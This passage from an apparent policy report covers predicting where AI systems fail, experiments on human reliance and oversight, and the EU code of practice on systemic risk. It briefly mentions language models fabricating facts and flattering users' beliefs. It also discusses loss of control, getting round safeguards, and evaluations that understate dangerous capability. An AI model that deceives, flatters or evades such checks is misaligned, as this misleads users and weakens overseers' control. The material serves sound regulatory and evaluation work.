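The area under the curve in this example is 0.76, close to what Zhou and colleagues found on new benchmarks. If the company rejects every question below 60%, the model answers 700 questions and gets 81% of them right. This prevents 170 of the 300 errors but blocks 130 right answers. If the company raises the limit to 80%, the model answers only 400 questions and gets 90% right, which prevents 260 errors but blocks 340 right answers.

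The best limit depends on the cost of each mistake. If a wrong answer costs the company €50 and a reply from its staff costs €10, the model should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below 20%. Assuming that the staff make no mistakes, the costs are:

- €15,000 if the model answers everything
- €10,000 if the staff answer everything
- €9,500 with a limit of 60%
- €8,000 with a limit of 80%

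These savings depend on calibration. If the model got only 80% of the questions in the top group right, the stricter rule would cost €10,000, and the company could just as well have left all the questions to its staff. The company would not notice the problem unless somebody checked a sample of the model's answers.

The company also has to rate every question before giving it to the model. Bean and colleagues, who use slightly fewer scales, count 16 calls to GPT-4o per question. Those calls could cost more than generating the answer. They built a cheaper rater that needs one pass per question.

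### Easy questions that still go wrong

Asking only easy questions may not be enough to avoid errors. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, a 2024 paper by some of the researchers who later developed ADeLe, found no range of easy tasks in which the language models of the time made no errors. ADeLe's curves cannot identify such a range either, because a logistic curve approaches 100% without ever reaching it.

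The problem persists in current models but is much smaller. The five best models tested by Kelly and colleagues got 96% to 98% of the easy questions right on a single try. They got all sixteen tries right in an average of 85.8% of question groups. An assessor predicts whether a single answer will be correct, so a bank that needs a question answered correctly every time would have to calculate or measure that reliability separately.

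The groups of near-copies raise a harder problem for ADeLe. Kelly and colleagues varied the names, clause order or layout across the four versions in each group but kept the difficulty the same. The rubrics should therefore rate the versions almost identically, and an assessor would make almost the same forecast for each. But a model that failed on one version was only slightly more likely than usual to fail on the others. Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model, answered all four versions correctly in 80.5% of the groups, compared with the 77.4% expected if failures within a group were independent.

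In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version. Across all models, 30 of 108 answers to that version were correct (28%), compared with 313 of 324 answers to the other three (97%). A single forecast of about 79% for the whole group would be right on average, but much too high for that version and too low for the others.

The result calls for some caution because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that had made models fail, and many of those questions contain images, which ADeLe does not cover. The best models did better on text alone. Still, the result suggests that some failures come from details that broad demand ratings miss.

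Other models' mistakes may help find these details. In 83 of the 122 groups in which at least two models failed, a single version accounted for at least half of the wrong answers. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* suggests using this kind of information, because a question that several strong systems get wrong is risky for the next system too. Such a predictor would need those systems' results on the question, but an ADeLe assessor can make predictions for a question that no model has been given.

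### Newer models, settings and agents

The 15 models in the ADeLe study, from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, are now old. The newest OpenAI model among them, o1, dates from December 2024. There appear to be no published tests of the assessors on models from 2026.

The scales are also less reliable for stronger models. Few of the 16,108 questions are good examples of level 5 or above, and the best of the 15 models still got a fair share of those right, so their highest ability levels are extrapolations. If a model answers nearly everything correctly up to level 5, the data don't cover the levels where its curve falls, and the estimate depends heavily on the artificial point at level 20. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the scales need harder questions. Adding them would barely change the older models' results, which is an advantage over methods that calculate difficulty from current models'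 results.

An assessor also applies to only one version of a model, and even to only one setting. Many current models let users choose how long the model reasons before it answers. When Kelly and colleagues reduced this reasoning effort from high to low, Gemini 4 Carbon's share of perfect groups in mathematics and rule-following fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. In vision, it fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. A profile measured at high effort would badly overstate the same model's mathematical reliability at low effort. Zhou and colleagues tested o1 at low effort, so its profile probably understates what the model could do at higher effort.

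With agents, it is unclear what counts as a single task to predict. An agent that books a business trip reads e-mails, searches for flights and fills in forms, and each step depends on the previous one. ADeLe rates questions that are complete from the start, written in English, and have an answer that a grader can check. Zhou and colleagues excluded tasks that call for long passages or have several valid answers, which leaves out much ordinary office work, such as summaries, letters and advice.

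Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, apply a similar approach to jobs. They profiled six AI systems on a different set of 18 abilities, including memory and self-control, and asked 410 employees in six fields which of these abilities mattered for their work. The resulting suitability score measures how well a system's strengths match what a job needs most, but not whether the system is good enough to do the job. Prunty and colleagues recommend using the score to decide what to try out, and then running a pilot.

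### How far to trust the ratings

ADeLe uses a language model to rate the questions that test language models. Prunty and colleagues argue that this is not circular, because the rater only applies rules that people have written and its own abilities are not being tested at that point. Zhou and colleagues also checked GPT-4o's ratings against human judgement. Five of them rated 50 questions for each scale, with three people rating each question, and agreed on final ratings. GPT-4o's agreement with these ratings averaged 0.86 and was 0.75 on the worst scale, on an index where researchers usually regard anything above 0.7 as good agreement.

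The five raters helped develop the method, so outsiders might agree less. According to the preprint, the levels also have no ground truth, so successful prediction is a more important test than rater agreement.

A rater can make the same mistakes as the model under test. Kelly and colleagues found that in 8% of wrong answers, the model had solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of reading the changed detail. If the rater overlooks the same detail, it will rate the question as a familiar one, and the assessor will confidently predict success. Using a rater from another developer might help. DeepSeek-V3, whose weights are public, agreed with the human verdicts almost as well as GPT-4o did (0.83). An authority could keep a fixed copy of such a model so that the scales do not change when a company updates or withdraws its model.

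### Tendencies and misuse

ADeLe's ability scales rest on the assumption that more ability never hurts. But a tendency can be too strong, and how strong is too strong depends on the question. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues show this with a system that has a bias towards red and must choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight bias leads to the wrong choice, but if the blue pot holds $200 instead, the bias can be quite strong and the system will still choose correctly.

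Their model therefore gives each question a lower and an upper limit, and the chance of success is high only when the system's tendency lies between them. To calculate that chance, the model multiplies a rising S-curve by a falling one. Without the upper limit, the formula becomes the ordinary curve for an ability. Tendencies measured on one set of questions also predicted behaviour on others. Zhou and colleagues want to add scales for tendencies to their catalogue, but the published version has none.

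In the AI Act example, the original hiring program wrongly rejected suitable applicants with a career break five times as often as those without one. Applications with and without a break are about equally long and hard to read, so ADeLe would give them similar ratings and an assessor would predict similar accuracy for both. The provider still has to compare the groups directly to find the error.

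ADeLe also does not assess the risk of misuse. A high level for natural sciences shows that a model knows a lot of chemistry, but not whether it can help someone past the particular step that keeps them from making a weapon. The ratings also do not record whether a correct answer would be harmful. A reject rule that accepts questions the model can answer well will therefore accept dangerous ones among them, unless a separate filter blocks them.

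### What a regulator could take from a profile

A regulator could use the ratings to check whether a provider's tests measure what the provider says they measure. None of the 20 benchmarks met both of the article's criteria, which are a good spread of difficulty on the intended abilities and low demands on all others. MedCalcBench, for example, is meant to test medical calculation, but its results depend largely on whether a model can find the right details in a long patient note. A provider that cites a high score as proof of skill in medical arithmetic may overstate the evidence.

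The regulator could also ask whether the tests cover the intended purpose. The provider would rate the demands of a few hundred typical requests and compare them with those of the test questions. If many requests combine demands that rarely occur together in the tests, the forecasts for those requests deserve little trust. The provider could then list those combinations in the instructions for use as circumstances that may affect accuracy.

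A warning such as "Expect errors when a question requires logic at level 4 or above" is precise, but few overseers could apply it without software. The human raters in the ADeLe study usually took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on a single scale. At that pace, rating one question on all 18 scales takes 11 to 22 minutes. Software could rate each question automatically and display the forecast next to the answer, but whether this would improve overseers' decisions is a separate question.

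A profile, like any test result, would not be enough for the regulator to decide how much risk is acceptable. To estimate how large the risk is, the regulator would also need the provider to report how severe each kind of error is and how often each kind of request occurs.

It may be most useful to require the provider to supply its forecasts in writing before the system goes into service. The deployer can then compare them with its logs, if somebody checks a random sample of the answers. Checking 400 answers that each had a forecast of 90% would give the true success rate to within about 3 percentage points either way. If the rate were 80%, the provider would have to correct the assessor or lower the stated accuracy. The deployer should repeat the check whenever the provider changes the model or its settings, because the old forecasts were made for a system that is no longer in use.

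## Experiments that tell people where an AI system fails

A warning about an AI system's limits reduces harm only if the overseer acts on it. The overseer should follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, which researchers call "appropriate reliance". Accepting a wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting a correct one is under-reliance.

Attempts to improve appropriate reliance have had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found that interventions helped in seven, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. The intervention closest to the AI Act's instructions for use is telling people which kinds of cases the system gets wrong.

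### Fake reviews, satellite images and birds

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, ran an experiment with 225 people recruited online. Each person classified 30 items in one of three tasks: deciding whether a hotel review was genuine, what a satellite image showed, or which of ten species a bird belonged to. Within each task, one group worked alone, a second saw an AI's answers, and a third saw the same answers plus "behavior descriptions", which were short statements about the AI, such as that it is 20% accurate for this type of item.

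The AI was a mock-up, so the researchers could fix how many mistakes each person saw:

| Items | Number | AI answers that were right | Description (third group only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary items | 20 | 19 (95%) | No |
| First weak spot | 5 | 2 (40%) | Yes |
| Second weak spot | 5 | 1 (20%) | Yes |

The AI was therefore right on 22 of 30 items (73%), although the researchers told participants that it was 90% accurate overall. The effect of the descriptions differed between tasks:

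| Task | The AI's weak spots | People with AI and descriptions, compared with people working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Reviews under 50 words; reviews with more than three exclamation marks | About 14 points more accurate, but still below the AI's own 73% |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant difference, since people working alone already got about 90% right |
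| Birds | Two species of wren; two species of woodpecker | About 8 points more accurate, and better than the AI alone |

A provider deciding whether to add a warning needs to compare people who see both the AI's answers and the descriptions with people who see only the answers. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between these groups in any of the three tasks. However, each group had only about 25 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

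Cabrera and colleagues identify two ways descriptions can help, one of which is by helping people spot the AI's failures. The clearest case is telling apart two species of woodpecker. People working alone could do this, but those who saw the AI's answers without a description did significantly worse because they believed the AI. People who saw both the answers and the description did significantly better than those who saw only the answers. In the other five weak spots, descriptions made no significant difference.

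The other mechanism, which surprised the researchers, was that people who saw descriptions also relied more on the AI for the ordinary items, where it was nearly always right. This effect was the more consistent of the two, but it was also too small to be significant compared with the group that saw only the AI's answers. The researchers suggest that when an AI's errors fall into a few labelled groups, it looks more dependable everywhere else.

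Describing a system's weak spots to users could backfire if the provider has missed one. If the instructions warn only about career breaks, for example, a recruiter may assume that the system's rejections of other applicants are sound. The experiment could not show this effect because its descriptions covered every weak spot.

People also made poor use of a bare percentage in the review task. Each review is either genuine or fake, so if an AI is right 20% of the time, a user who always picks the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. A participant who accepted the AI's answer on the 20 ordinary reviews and reversed it on the ten with descriptions would have got 26 of 30 (87%) right without reading any of them. Participants who were given descriptions averaged about 70%. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that they did not know whether to overrule the AI even when they knew it was probably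 wrong. An instruction such as "choose the opposite" might have worked better than the error rate.

The descriptions appeared on the screen beside each affected item. This is much closer to the software company's mark on applications with a long gap than to a warning in a manual, so the results are weak evidence of whether a manual would help. Even with the descriptions in front of them, people in the review task started out no better than those without descriptions and improved only with practice. Their trust ratings for the AI also did not differ from the other group's, so a survey of overseers' trust would not have detected the change in how they used it.

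### When the AI's suggestion is wrong

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) studied a newer system and harder questions. It compared GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI language model, with more than 420 people on questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long texts and deception. On 122 questions where the model was least confident, some participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation.

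| | Share of the 122 questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| People working alone | 28.4% |
| Model alone | 37.7% |
| People who saw the model's two likeliest answers | 38.3% |

The assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly and by 5.3 points on questions it had answered wrongly, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. About two thirds of the improvement came from people adopting correct answers that the model would have given anyway. Participants also tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

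The 5.3 points may still be a real gain, since the sample was small. The study doesn't contradict the woodpecker result, because participants saw suggested answers rather than a description of the model's limits. It suggests that showing people more of an AI's reasoning is a poor substitute for telling them when to doubt it.

An organisation could instead try to send people only the questions that the model will get wrong. Xu and colleagues tried this on a larger set of 952 questions, using the model's confidence and people's own confidence to decide whose answer to use. The best rule raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the model was wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect rule would have added about 9 points. The model's confidence was too similar for right and wrong answers to identify most of these questions. On the tests of deception, it was no better than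 chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Xu and colleagues did not try forecasts from a separate tool, such as ADeLe's assessors, which might do better.

They also tested a method that splits each question into smaller ones and gives people the parts on which the model has low confidence. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts but fell by 42 points on graduate-level science, though each category had few questions. Accuracy did not change on the tests of deception. The model had split those conversations by subject, such as gardening advice, and none of the parts covered whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. An overseer who works from an AI-prepared summary could miss a problem in the same way.

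### How people react to a record of errors

People can also learn a system's limits by watching it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written requests. The tool failed on one, three or five of them. Some participants saw it fail only on the simplest diagrams, and others only on the most complex.

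Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. Under the rules, their best strategy was to bid exactly what that chance was worth to them. For someone who cared only about the expected payment and expected the tool to succeed as often as it had before, that was 50 cents multiplied by its past success rate.

| Failures in ten attempts | Value of the chance at that success rate | Average bid |
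|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

People bid less after seeing more failures, but they adjusted too little. The value of the chance fell by 20 cents between the first row and the last, while the average bid fell by only 6 cents. Participants had to write their own requests and may reasonably have doubted that they could do it well. That would explain low bids overall, but it doesn't fully explain why bids responded so weakly to a success rate that the researchers had just shown them.

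Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, because a tool that fails at simple things seems unpredictable. The average bids, 23 and 25 cents, did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that people can accept an odd pattern of errors if they can see it clearly. For example, people aren't confused by a calculator that is superhuman at arithmetic but can't do anything else.

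The pattern in this experiment was unusually clear because every failure was at one end of the difficulty scale. Language models' failures are often much more scattered, as Kelly and colleagues found with near-copies of the same question. Cabrera and colleagues cite earlier research in which people worked best with systems whose errors were simple to describe and did not vary at random. A description therefore seems most likely to help with a system like car A, which failed on winding roads, and can do little for one like car E.

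### Members of the public with medical questions

The largest of these studies tested whether a model's own score predicts how well people do with its help. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of everyday medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the problem and choose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different language model, and a fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search.

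The models did very well at naming conditions when the researchers gave them the full description. Most of that performance was lost on the way to the participant's answer:

| Stage | Share of cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full description | 91–99% |
| Model's suggestions during the conversation | 66–73% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% |

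The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for people without a language model as for people with one. The two groups were about equally good at choosing the right level of care, and did so 43% of the time overall. The models alone chose the right level of care 56% of the time on average.

The first loss, between the top two rows, arose partly because people gave the model too little information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out necessary information, and only seven of those 16 people added symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

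The second loss arose because participants could not reliably tell which suggestions were correct. A model suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of them were correct. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 39% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

Bean, Payne and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. The models scored over 80% on matching questions from medical licensing exams in several cases where the people using them scored below 20%. A language model playing the patient got better results than real people did, and its scores for naming conditions had no relationship to the human scores.

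The participants were members of the public who had no duty to oversee the model, and nobody had told them its limits. The three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable and may ask better questions. But the models already named a relevant condition in nearly every case, so more medical knowledge would not have fixed the problem. A provider that reports only the model's own accuracy in the instructions for use could therefore be reporting a figure that its customers cannot achieve.

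### Why knowing the limits may not be enough

Automation bias is one reason. An overseer may accept wrong outputs, and may also overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm. The hiring program, for example, fails to mark one long gap in ten, and a recruiter who depends on the marks will miss those applicants. Language models may make the bias worse. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that these models state invented facts as fluently and confidently as true ones, and that they tend to agree with what the user already believes. This misleads professionals too. The paper mentions lawyers who gave a court six citations to cases that a language model had made up.

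Overseers also lack time. At four minutes per application, a recruiter who checks the hiring program's marked rejections needs about 42 minutes to find each wrong one, even if the recruiter never misses a mistake. If the provider improved the program until only one marked rejection in 100 was wrong, finding each one would take almost seven hours. Checking therefore seems less worthwhile as the system improves, and a manager who rewards speed will strengthen that impression. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that people who face more than they can process tend to accept the model's output without verifying it.

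Sometimes overseers can't independently check an AI system's output. Telling people to distrust the AI on woodpeckers worked because they could look at the bird themselves. Fake reviews are much harder to judge. People working alone identified them only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, so even when they knew the AI was unreliable, they had little else to rely on. A warning is most useful on tasks where the overseer performs better than the system, and providers rarely measure which tasks those are.

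Finally, the system may change after people have learned its limits. Of the rejections the hiring program recommended for people with career breaks, 22% were wrong before it was retrained and 10% after. A recruiter who had learned to distrust the first version would now overturn too many correct rejections. If the retraining had also created a new weakness, the recruiter would not know to look for it. Cabrera and colleagues suggest sending users a new description with each update, which might help if updates are infrequent enough for people to read the descriptions.

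### The objection that oversight rules give false reassurance

Legal scholars and psychologists disagree about what to conclude from this kind of evidence. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world and raised two objections. First, most research suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them. Second, the policies make matters worse, because a government can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say. If something goes wrong, that official takes the blame instead of the agency or the company that supplied the algorithm.

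One of Green's examples is the European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, which described human oversight and other measures as "strictly necessary" to reduce risks to safety and fundamental rights. According to Green, policymakers rarely cite evidence that oversight achieves this, and when they do cite research on how people work with algorithms, they usually mention its limits.

Green would still allow government agencies to use algorithms with human oversight, but would require them first to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for a decision and give evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. An algorithm that violates fundamental rights would fail at the first step, regardless of who supervised it.

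These experiments may underestimate how well trained overseers would do, because most last minutes rather than months, and the participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. But expertise does not guarantee good oversight. Bean, Payne and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists with AI assistance read chest X-rays no better than radiologists without it, and both groups did worse than the AI alone.

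A better reply to Green's objection is that unreliable oversight can still be worth having. The software company needs its customer's recruiter to catch only 22% of the marked mistakes to stay within its own limit. An overseer who misses most errors may be good enough if the provider has reduced the errors first and relies on a measured detection rate. The objection applies fully when nobody has measured that rate.

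Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, reply by broadening what oversight means. Green's article is about a person who judges individual outputs as they appear. The framework by Gaube, Langer and their co-authors adds people who work on a longer timescale, and their example is a hospital that uses AI to find bleeding in brain scans:

| Layer | Who acts | What they can do |
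|---|---|---|
| Real-time | A radiologist | Correct the AI's report on one patient |
| Systemic | A developer or safety officer | Notice declining accuracy over many scans and have the model retrained |
| Compliance | A compliance officer | Use patient reports to enforce legal and contractual duties |

Telling people where an AI system fails helps with errors that they cannot detect from a single case. An analyst with six months of records could see that a hiring program rejects suitable people with career breaks five times as often as other suitable people, but a recruiter who reads a single rejection could not.

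Gaube and colleagues also break the overseer's job into steps that can each fail. The person must have the relevant information, notice it, interpret it correctly, have the authority to intervene, and have a practical way to do so. The behaviour descriptions mainly address the first three steps. A recruiter who knows when the program is wrong may still not correct it if the employer penalises every override.

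The framework includes a template for recording who is responsible for what. The researchers tried it on four uses, including hiring, where they found that each of two overseers might leave the work to the other. They did not measure whether filling it in reduced errors. They also agree with much of Green's case, including that the mere presence of an overseer can create an illusion of control and that overseers can become scapegoats. They define oversight as effective only if it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which is close to Green's demand for evidence.

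### Testing whether oversight works

An auditor could assess compliance with Article 14 using a checklist. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* suggests possible items, such as whether the overseer has heard about automation bias, has had adequate training and has a stop button. A checklist is inexpensive, but a company could pass it even if its overseer never catches a mistake. The auditor could instead have overseers work with the system for a set period and count how many errors they find and correct. AESIA's "forced error" mode is a simple version of such a test.

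The tester first has to decide what counts as success. Suppose three overseers each review 100 outputs, ten of which are wrong:

| | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs overturned | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 90% |
| Overturns too much | 7 of 10 | 15 of 90 | 82% |
| Tells right from wrong | 7 of 10 | 3 of 90 | 94% |

A test that counted only the errors caught would give the second and third overseers equal scores, and a test of final accuracy would score the second below the first, who does nothing. But the second may be preferable to the first. In hiring, the second overseer prevents seven wrong rejections but causes 15 unnecessary interviews, which is worthwhile if a wrong rejection does more than about twice as much harm as an unnecessary interview. The Act does not specify how to weigh these harms, so the provider or the employer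 has to decide.

Whether the result counts as an improvement also depends on the comparison. In the fake-review task, people with the AI and its descriptions did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. An employer replacing a fully manual process would see an improvement, while one considering full automation would conclude that involving people made the results worse.

Some risks have no agreed right answer to compare with. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* gives the example of fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once. An overseer who corrects every output that is unfair under one definition could make other outputs unfair under another.

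Rare errors are also hard to test for, because a test has to include enough of them. Measuring a detection rate of around 50% to within 10 percentage points either way takes about 96 errors. About one in ten of the hiring program's marked rejections is wrong, so the recruiter would have to review roughly 1,000 marked rejections. That would take 67 hours and require nearly as many as this chain produces in a year. For a system that is wrong once in 1,000 outputs, the same test would take 96,000 outputs and, at the same pace, 6,400 hours.

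The tester can save time by planting errors. If half of the cases are wrong, the recruiter needs to review only 192 cases, which takes about 13 hours. But a recruiter who finds a mistake in every second application will soon start looking for mistakes, whereas in real oversight long stretches often pass without one. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to this kind of passive monitoring because their vigilance declines. The rarer real errors are, therefore, the more the test with planted errors is likely to overstate the recruiter's detection rate.

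Recruiting participants need not be expensive. Bean, Payne and colleagues paid theirs £2.25 each, or about £2,900 for all 1,298. But those participants were members of the public, and a hospital that wants to know whether its radiologists catch an AI's mistakes has to take radiologists away from patients. These experiments also require someone who can design the study and interpret the results, and small companies are unlikely to have such a person. A provider could run one test for all its customers, but a result from a quiet office may not hold in a busy one.

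*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* suggests combining the two approaches by running an experiment wherever the checklist leaves doubt. The choice could also depend on how much the safety case relies on the overseer. If a system would meet its limits even with nobody watching, a checklist may be enough. The hiring program misses its limit without the recruiter, so its provider should have to measure how many mistakes recruiters catch. How often to repeat the test is unsettled, since both the software and the staff change. A company that updates its program every month could not run a 67-hour test each time, so it would have to decide in advance which changes are large enough to require a new test.

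## The EU code of practice for general-purpose models

The software company could test its hiring program on job applications because it knew what the program was for. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose. The same language model can sort job applications, explain a prescription and look for security holes in a bank's software, and its provider can't know which of these tasks customers will give it. The AI Act therefore regulates such models mainly according to what they can do.

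### What every provider must document

Article 53 applies to all general-purpose models. Providers must document how they trained and tested the model and what the test results were. They must give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

The provider must also give companies that build the model into their own products enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations under the Act. Recital 101 explains that one model may form the basis of many different systems, whose makers need to understand it well.

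Suppose the software company rebuilds its hiring program on another provider's language model. It still has to test the program on applicants with career breaks, since the model's provider has probably never done so. Article 53 gives the company limited help, because the minimum list of information in Annex XII includes the model's intended tasks, maximum input length and licence terms, but no error rates. On a strict reading, the general duty to explain limitations could cover error rates, but a provider can complete the list without giving any.

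### Systemic risk and the 10^25 presumption

The duty to test for large-scale dangers applies only to models with systemic risk. A systemic risk is one specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through the products that use the model.

Measuring capability takes time, so the Act adds a presumption based on computing power. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. A common rule of thumb gives the approximate number:

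operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments in its training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the 10^25 threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25, so the presumption of systemic risk applies. The provider must then notify the Commission, but may argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

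A provider can estimate this number before training begins, which makes it convenient for planning. But it is a crude measure of capability because it ignores the computing power a model uses when it answers. That computing power can greatly affect performance, as Gemini 4 Carbon's results at low reasoning effort showed.

The threshold also stays fixed while the most advanced models improve. The independent experts who drafted the EU's code of practice on systemic risk raised this problem in a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had assumed that the rules would cover 5 to 15 providers, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to consider raising it, to let providers contest the presumption quickly, and to explore thresholds based on capability.

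For models with systemic risk, Article 55 requires providers to:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- track and report serious incidents
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack

According to Recital 110, systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, which is a reason for tying these duties to capability. Under Recital 114, providers should assess risks before releasing a model and keep assessing them throughout its life.

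### From a list of dangers to a decision

Article 55 doesn't specify how to carry out these duties, so the Commission appointed experts to write a code of practice with the help of companies, researchers and civil society. Its Safety and Security chapter covers systemic risk. The Code is voluntary, and providers can show compliance in other ways. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code in 2025, while Meta declined.

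A provider that signs has to assess four risks for every model:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The provider must also look for other systemic risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. The Code lists 14 capabilities that could contribute to these risks, such as operating autonomously, and 10 propensities, such as acting without reasonable regard for the law. It also lists 13 "affordances" and other sources of risk, including access to tools and the level of human oversight. A model with modest capabilities can therefore count as riskier once its provider connects it to a power station's controls.

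The provider next develops scenarios for each risk to help it decide what to test. In one, a small criminal group might use the model to break into a water company's network and shut down the pumps. The group would need the model to find a weakness, write code that exploits it and avoid detection.

Before testing, the provider gathers information that doesn't depend on the model, such as records of past attacks and interviews with experts. It then evaluates the model. The Code's examples of suitable methods include question sets, practical tasks, adversarial testing and "human uplift studies", which compare people working with and without the model's help. The provider must also do open-ended testing to look for unexpected abilities.

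The provider uses this evidence to estimate the probability and severity of harm. If it puts the yearly chance of a successful attack on a water company at 1% to 5%, and the damage at €100 million to €500 million, the expected damage is between €1 million and €25 million a year. The range is wide because the tests measure what the model can do but not how many criminals will try. The Code also allows a verbal rating such as "moderate", which avoids false precision but would be hard for an inspector to check against later events.

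The provider compares the results with the risk tiers in its Safety and Security Framework. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The framework also describes the safeguards each tier requires. Many companies already use such capability thresholds.

The Code requires a safety margin between the measured result and the tier. Suppose a tier begins at 50% of the steps in a simulated break-in, and a model completes 42%. If better methods have raised earlier models' scores by up to 10 points after official testing, this model's true score could be as high as 52%, so a careful provider would treat the tier as reached.

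The provider may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back, and then repeat the assessment. The company decides what is acceptable, as with the hiring program's 12% limit. But it must justify its criteria in a framework that the AI Office receives before release, so the Office can at least object to a lax tier.

Finally, the provider files a Model Report with the AI Office by the time it releases the model. In it, the provider must explain why the risks are acceptable and under which foreseeable conditions this explanation would no longer hold. This second part is the Code's closest equivalent to operating conditions. A provider might write that its explanation would no longer hold if someone stole the model or customers connected it to industrial equipment.

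The provider must update the report when such a condition arises, and normally every six months for its most capable models. The Office doesn't have to approve a Model Report. A provider acting in good faith may also file the full version up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim one, so a dangerous model could be in use before any official has read the evidence.

### The rules for testing

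Appendix 3 of the Code sets standards for the evaluations in a full risk assessment.

| Requirement | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|
| Internal validity | Get an accurate result within the test, for instance by using enough tasks, repeating runs and keeping the test questions out of the training data |
| External validity | Make the result a good guide to behaviour outside the test, and record how the test differs from real use |
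| Reproducibility | Allow others to get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions |
| Elicitation | Use state-of-the-art methods to bring out what the model can do |
| Testing of safeguards | Check whether they work when someone tries to get round them |
| Qualified staff | Combine technical skill with knowledge of the danger, such as biology |
| Resources | Give testers enough time, computing power, engineering help and access |

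The Code suggests that evaluation staff have a PhD or equivalent experience, have designed a recognised test for the risk, or have worked for three years in a relevant field. It suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Testers should have access, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. A model that refuses every question about poisons may still be able to give detailed answers, which an attacker could get by removing the refusals.

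Outside evaluators must normally test the model too. They may not depend on the provider financially or be under its management. The provider may not analyse their test runs without permission, because if it saw the questions, it could train the model on them. If the provider looks early enough and finds no qualified evaluator, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days, it can go ahead without one, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty in its decision.

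This exception could become important, because few organisations combine knowledge of weapons or hacking with experience of testing AI. The Code also leaves open how much paid work an evaluator can do for one provider before becoming dependent on it. The AI Office has held a workshop on such questions, described in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. It also seeks expert advice on "embedded" evaluations through the Commission's *Call for participants*.

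### When a low score is misleading

A low score on a test of dangerous ability may only reflect weak elicitation. Suppose evaluators give one model a set of break-in tasks in three ways, and it has the same chance of success on every task:

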